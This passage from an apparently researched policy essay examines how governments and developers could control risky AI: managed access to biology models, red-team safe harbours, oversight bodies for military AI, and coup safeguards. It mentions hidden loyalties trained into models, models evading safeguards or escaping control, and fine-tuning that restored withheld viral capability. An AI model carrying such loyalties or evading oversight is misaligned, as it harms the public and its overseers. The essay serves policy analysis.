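2. Software compares each sequence that the model generates for her with known ones and estimates what it does. A flu vaccine has to resemble part of a flu virus, so the software will probably flag some of her harmless designs. Somebody then has to judge whether they fit her stated purpose.
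3. The host watches how she uses the model over months. If she moves to a different virus without telling anyone, her activity no longer matches her declaration, and the host may ask why or suspend her.

Identity checks and monitoring compensate for each other's weaknesses. An identity check at the start can't detect a user who later begins to misuse the tool, and monitoring is of limited use if the host doesn't know who the user is.

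If the host suspends a scientist by mistake, her university is her obvious ally, because it vouched for her and has other staff who need the model. But the university can only ask the host to restore her access, because the host controls the servers. Such mistakes will be common if misuse is rare. Suppose a host has 20,000 users, two of whom mean harm, and its monitoring catches both but also flags one in a hundred of the others. It will flag about 200 innocent scientists, so a good appeals procedure would mostly serve innocent people.

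### What the evidence shows

There is little evidence yet on whether such schemes stop anyone. After publishing the framework, NTI still had to define its risk tiers and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access, according to Yassif, who works there.

The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 are one reason for caution about vouching. The FBI concluded that they came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone didn't prove the case. If the FBI was right, Ivins would have passed almost any institutional check, and only the monitoring layer would have had much chance of catching him.

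There is more evidence on withholding training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA that anyone may download, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that it would be poor at designing them. Other researchers then trained the model further on data about viruses that infect humans, and it improved, including at one kind of prediction about the Covid virus. This result is early, and better predictions are far from a working virus. It suggests that the data matter, which supports restricting them, but also that leaving them out of an open model achieves little if a skilled user can get them elsewhere and train the model on them. A developer that keeps the weights private can refuse to allow this further training.

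Withholding data about human viruses from a model also makes it less useful to people who make vaccines against them.

### Outsiders who test the models

Some scientists need access to a model to find out whether it is dangerous. They have to request outputs that its developer forbids, so an automatic monitor cannot distinguish them from people trying to misuse the model.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they report flaws responsibly. To screen out people posing as researchers, a developer could let universities or another outside body approve applicants, and let those whose accounts it suspends appeal. Outside approval would take part of the decision about access away from the company whose product is being tested.

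A safe harbour protects people who can already use a model, but it doesn't give anyone access to a model that the developer has withheld, or let them examine its weights. In biology, it also leaves open the question the NSABB faced about what to publish. A tester who gets a model to produce something dangerous perhaps shouldn't publish the finding in full, and she needs someone she can safely report it to.

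Developers grant deeper access to a few groups they choose, such as the four evaluators that OpenAI named in November. Anthropic let the non-profit SecureBio review the unredacted chemical and biological part of its February 2026 risk report. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* quotes SecureBio's description of the review as "the first of its kind". The review was valuable because it let outsiders check reasoning that the public couldn't see, but checking a company's report on its model is not the same as testing the model. Reviewers who depend on a company's invitation also have some reason to soften their criticism.

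### Who gets left out

A scheme that relies on universities to vouch for people works best for those at universities the host has heard of. A large American or British university has a compliance office, but a small college in a poor country may not, and an independent researcher has nobody to vouch for her. Governments also treat institutions differently depending on the country. The 2026 policy bars American agencies from funding life-science research in a "country of concern" and requires them to judge whether an institution elsewhere abroad can provide adequate oversight before they fund research there.

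The H5N1 case shows that this affects safety as well as fairness. The health officials who most needed the withheld details included those in the countries where the virus was circulating. If the promised system had existed in 2012 and had ranked applicants by their institutions' reputations, some of these officials might have been among the last to get access.

Supporters of managed access can reasonably reply that open release favours rich institutions too, because a free model is little use to a laboratory without the computers to run it. Most biological tools carry little risk and could stay open, so the checks would affect only a minority of uses. NTI makes fair access for legitimate researchers one of the framework's two principles, and wants funders to cover some or all of the computing costs of developers who host their models under managed access. A small laboratory might then be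 able to use a model over the internet that it could not run itself.

This reply addresses the cost of computing better than the problem of trust. The NSABB's own argument about cooperation suggests handling trust by letting health ministries or the World Health Organization vouch for scientists whose universities a host doesn't know. The host would still have to decide which ministries to believe, and American and Chinese hosts would probably choose different ones.

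## Proposals for who should have the final say

Managed access can sort users by risk, but someone still has to decide whether to allow a use that a government wants and the developer thinks is unwise. Most proposals would give that decision to Congress, a commission or joint board, a state-owned AI project, or a body run jointly by several countries.

To compare the proposals, suppose a military command wants a company's model to fly attack drones that have lost their radio link. The drones would search for and attack enemy radar trucks, and nobody could approve a strike or call it off. In the company's tests, about one in twenty of the vehicles the model chose was an ordinary lorry. If the errors are independent, forty strikes would have about an 87 percent chance of hitting at least one lorry. The command's lawyers consider the operation lawful, since no rule sets an acceptable error rate,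 but the company's scientists think the model can't do the job.

### Limits written by Congress

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, with detailed rules on military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would put the Pentagon's present standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into statute and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The rules would bar AI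 from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A statute would stop the Pentagon from changing the standard by itself. On 5 June President Trump told the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the policy behind the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract.

The committee's text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and its limits on domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. It would therefore regulate one of the two uses that Anthropic refused and do little about the other. The testing office may also be too weak for its new job, since the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The House bill defers more to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association, the House would tell the Pentagon to update its own policy while taking many of the same issues into account.

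By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In early December leaders of both chambers were reconciling the two versions. They had agreed to add limits on chip sales to China and expected to release the package within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Until they publish it, outsiders can't tell which version of the weapons rules it contains. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because of disagreements over spending and Iran, although Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

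A separate Senate bill would require AI companies to tell the Pentagon more about the models it buys. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on 8 October that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Each company would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights and whether the model has evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. It would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days it would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

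This would help with the problem in the Claude litigation, where the government feared hidden changes in a model but had little evidence about them. But the information would go to the Pentagon, which is one side of the disagreement, and scientists outside the company would learn nothing from it. Congress sees somewhat more than those scientists do. Lawfare noted that last year's defence law gave it more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis.

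Three other proposals concern models in general, and they differ most in who could stop one:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced, would set federal safety standards for powerful models. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would generally preserve state laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A draft that she and Obernolte released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to her changes.
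- **The SAFE AI Act** exists only as an outline. It includes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- **Anthropic's draft bill** would leave the decision to a judge. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, but no other department or official could suspend one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

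Anthropic's proposal looks like a response to June, when Commerce shut down two of its models without going to a judge. A hearing would make the government produce its evidence, which it never did publicly over Fable. But the proposal covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so a judge couldn't consider the drones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

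The November 2026 elections make some legislation more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several future committee chairs oppose it because it would take work from them.

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats would then need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021, which is one reason to attach AI rules to that bill. But the present Congress is finishing this year's version, so the new majority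 will have to wait for the next one.

Defenders of the Pentagon can object that a legislature can't foresee the operations its laws will govern. A rule that every operator must be able to stop every weapon would make sense over a city but might lead to defeat in a battle where the enemy jams all radio. Congress answers that it can write exceptions and that voters can remove its members. This answer seems right for broad prohibitions, such as the one on nuclear launch, but is weaker for questions about how well a particular model works, because the company may replace that model within months.

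### A civilian commission or a joint board

A standing body could review each model and each use. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the most capable AI models and audit their developers, but their proposal did not give it authority over how the Pentagon uses a licensed model.

One proposal is a commission for AI modeled on the 1946 Atomic Energy Commission. The President would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. The commission would hold the weights of the most dangerous models, its own scientists would test them, and the armed forces would apply to it for approval of each new kind of use. Under the 1946 Act, only the military could take an objection to the President. A commission for AI could give its technical advisers the same right, so the President would at least hear their reasons before deciding.

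Keeping custody of AI models would be harder than it was with bomb cores, because a commission that gave a military command a copy of a model's weights would have no more control over that copy than a company would. To keep control, the commission would have to run the models on its own servers and let commands connect to them. Commands would object to this for the same reasons they object to depending on a company's servers, and the drones in the example couldn't connect to anything.

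Critics also doubt that a commission would be expert or independent. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the laboratories that had built the bomb, but most people who understand frontier models work for the companies. A commission would have to hire from the firms it judges, and many of its staff would expect to go back. A fixed term doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the reasons for removal in its statute. Supporters can reply that firing a commissioner over a decision creates a public record of the disagreement, while a Pentagon official who changes his mind under pressure usually leaves none.

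A joint board would be easier to set up, because a President can create one by directive, as Clinton did for GPS. The Pentagon and a civilian department would each provide one of its two chairs, and the President would settle any disputes the chairs couldn't resolve. Like the GPS board, it could have a fixed review date, so that a developer's restriction would lapse after a year unless the model failed again in new tests.

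The nearest existing body is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which the fiscal 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to create, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A civilian, the deputy secretary of defence, and an officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lead it, but both work for the department that wants the models. The committee plans for future AI and has no power to settle disputes with suppliers.

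### One public project

The state could avoid disputes with suppliers by building the models itself, and it already has the beginnings of a public project. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The Secretary of Energy runs the platform, and the President's science adviser leads the overall mission. The order calls for strict vetting of users. The department works with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, instead of replacing them.

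The same department also designs and maintains America's nuclear weapons, so its scientists and its weapons programme share laboratories and sometimes machines. In 2024 Los Alamos unveiled Venado, a supercomputer for open research in fields such as materials and energy. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Later that year Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network, where it was no longer available for open research.

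A researcher without a clearance lost access to a machine that the public had paid for, and no outside body had to approve the move, though the weapons laboratories may well have had the better use for it. Public ownership left the decision to the government, but it did not give the government's scientists priority over its weapons programme or give the losing side anywhere to complain.

Some people want to go much further than Genesis. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Supporters of a single project argue that one heavily guarded site could protect weights better than several companies do. They also argue that developers in the same country would no longer race one another, so the project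 could stop for a few months to fix a problem, and that elected officials rather than shareholders would control a technology that might decide wars.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and argued against it. They were unsure whether centralising would improve security, because a single project would attract more determined spies and might push China to race harder. Their main objection was that it would concentrate power by putting the most capable systems under one chain of command. With several developers, each can expose or outbid the others, and a government that abuses one model faces people who have access to another.

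They seem right to give this the most weight. In the Claude dispute, both sides could walk away because other firms existed. If there were only one project, neither could, and every disagreement would become an internal matter among people with security clearances.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that formal nationalisation is unlikely without a crisis. Courts could not quickly resolve the questions a takeover would raise about compensation, patents and the constitution. The article predicts that state control will instead grow in stages, from mandatory reporting, to government say over risky releases, to classified development and priority access for the state. Beijing could seize a laboratory much more easily, but it also has reason to hold back, since researchers might leave or work more slowly under a bureaucracy.

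The article lists military dependence as one trigger for stronger control. If models become central to targeting or cyber operations, the state will want guaranteed access and the power to override a company's refusal. Buying the hardware is one way to get closer to that. The Trump administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted the money through a party-line budget procedure, which will be of little use to it once Democrats control Congress. Even with its own data centres, the Pentagon would still need suppliers for the models.

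### A multinational body

The oldest plan for putting a dual-use technology under international control dates from March 1946, when consultants led by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as their leading scientist, wrote a report for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They first considered inspection but concluded that it would not work. If every country ran its own uranium plants and promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to detect when a plant suited to both peaceful and military use switched from one to the other.

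The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed dividing nuclear work according to how dangerous it was. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that could produce bomb material. Countries could run safer activities, such as research reactors, under its licence. The authority would spread its dangerous plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would immediately know what it intended and would have plants of their own with which to respond.

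Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, with controls to follow, and he wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

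Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and better wording could hardly have solved that. A plan for AI would face the same difficulty if the country with the best models had to share them before it could be sure that others had stopped building their own. The consultants also relied on the seizure of a uranium plant as a warning, but if a government copied a model's weights, the originals would stay in place and other countries might not notice. Chips are more like uranium, because few factories can make the best ones and a country can't copy them like a file.

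Three later models avoid parts of this problem. The first is "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Each CERN member state has one vote, whatever it pays. Under its 1953 convention, CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. A copy of CERN would benefit university researchers. Armed forces would get nothing directly, but they could read whatever it published, which is a serious drawback if the results include how to build a dangerous model. Many people who use the phrase mean only a large, shared, publicly funded laboratory, without the rule on publication.

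Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter arrangement in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits, while narrower AI could continue freely. The proposal explicitly leaves aside whether governments would agree to a ban and how they would enforce it, which are the hard parts, as Baruch found. Control of a worldwide monopoly would also be worth more than control of any national project.

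In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. They argue that it fits AI better than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will use AI mainly for business. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment. Under the 1964 agreement the United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, which meant 73.5 percent of the vote.

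| Countries in favour | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61 | Fails |
| United States, Britain and Canada | 73.15 | Fails |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails |

The United States could block anything important, but it always needed at least two allies to get a proposal through. The western Europeans held 30.5 percent of the vote, so they could block the United States if they voted together. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40 percent. A proposal then needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. The United States could no longer block a proposal that everyone else supported.

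Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes accept limits on its control in exchange for money, customers and goodwill, and may accept more later. It is weaker evidence about military technology, because its permanent agreement did not allow it to provide specialised services for military purposes. The Soviet Union also stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik. That mattered little for telephone calls, but a rival AI project would be far more worrying. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that might include China. The Cairo Review argues that this could give the US and Chinese governments a place to discuss release thresholds before they conclude that only state control is safe, but it expects major political obstacles.

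### What happens to the drones

The four families would send the command's request to different people.

| Arrangement | Who appoints those who decide | Who can veto | Who sees the test results | Where the loser can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence rules | The President, for the Pentagon's senior officials | Pentagon reviewers | The Pentagon, and Congress later | To Congress, informally |
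| Commission on the 1946 model | The President, with the Senate's consent | The commission, unless the President overrules it | The commission, its advisers and the military | To the President |
| National project | The President | The project's head | Cleared staff | To the head's superiors |
| Body on the Intelsat model | Member governments | The United States, or enough allies together | Members' representatives | Nowhere outside the body |

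Under the Senate's rules, Pentagon officials would probably settle the dispute. The rules require that operators be able to intervene, which seems to rule out a drone that nobody can reach. A lawyer for the command might answer that operators can intervene until the link fails, and that the drone's instructions count as a fail-safe. The testing office would also have to decide whether a drone that gets one lorry in twenty wrong is robust enough, since the rules give no figure. Under the House version, the department would also write the standard. The company could still refuse to sell, and the command could then ask another supplier.

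A commission would hear the scientists and the command on the same record. If the commission refused, the Secretary of Defense could take the case to the President, who would at least learn about the lorries before the operation. The 1950 meeting on the hydrogen bomb lasted seven minutes, and this process would be an improvement only if the President gave the case more time. A joint board's cases would probably also reach the President, because its two chairs would disagree.

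In a national project, the scientists would be government employees. Their director might support them, but if the Secretary of Defense insisted, someone in the White House would choose between two officials who both work for the President. The scientists could resign or take classified concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but they couldn't publish the error rate.

A body modelled exactly on CERN would refuse the command because its request is military. A body modelled on Intelsat would put the request to a vote. With the 1964 shares, the Americans would need at least two allies, such as Britain and France, and those governments might reasonably ask what happens if one of the lorries is full of refugees. The vote might take weeks, which would be a serious drawback in a war, although armies have usually known months ahead that they would want a weapon like this.

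The commission handles this request best, mainly because it brings the test results to someone who can refuse it and doesn't need the drones. It would do much worse with a hundred such requests a week. For those, a law with a numerical limit on errors would be faster, and the commission could set the limit.

### Safeguards under any owner

All these arrangements assume that the people at the top want to follow the rules. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens if they don't. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many other people, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI that does their work removes that obstacle. The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into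 a system that many institutions then use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at, for example, hacking or military planning.

One proposal is for developers and governments to agree on rules that require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Another is for independent experts to audit models for hidden loyalties, and for security strong enough to stop a company's own senior staff from tampering with them. A third is to give several institutions access to the strongest systems. A legislature or court that is supposed to check an executive with advanced AI may need AI of its own.

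Sharing access more widely also creates more opportunities for theft and careless use, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos. Wider access and security conflict less if the additional users are a few oversight bodies that can log in to use the model but don't receive its weights. But in the United States, the executive branch now has a say in who gets such models first, and no rule entitles Congress or the courts to the same access.

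In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them not to, because an agent that obeys every order could be a perfect henchman. American military law already treats soldiers in roughly this way. They must obey lawful orders, but they can't excuse a crime by citing an order that any person of ordinary sense would have known was illegal.

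A model could follow a similar standard. It would refuse an order to fire on a crowd of unarmed protesters, and would refer doubtful cases to a military lawyer instead of deciding for itself. Unlike Anthropic's exclusions, this standard would not deny a customer any lawful use. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that trained such refusals into a model without being asked would still run a legal risk. The Pentagon could remove most of that risk by requesting the refusals in the contract.

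Commanders can fairly object that an enemy who learned what makes the model refuse could trigger a refusal, perhaps by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. A model also depends on the information it gets from people and sensors, so a commander planning a massacre could describe the victims as combatants. And whoever holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. The audits that Davidson and his co-authors propose would help with that, if the auditors could examine the version in use, not just the one the company delivered.

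None of this would stop the drones. Their order is probably lawful, so a law-following model would carry it out. It would attack the lorries because it had misidentified them as radar trucks, and the same error would lead it to classify the attack as legal.
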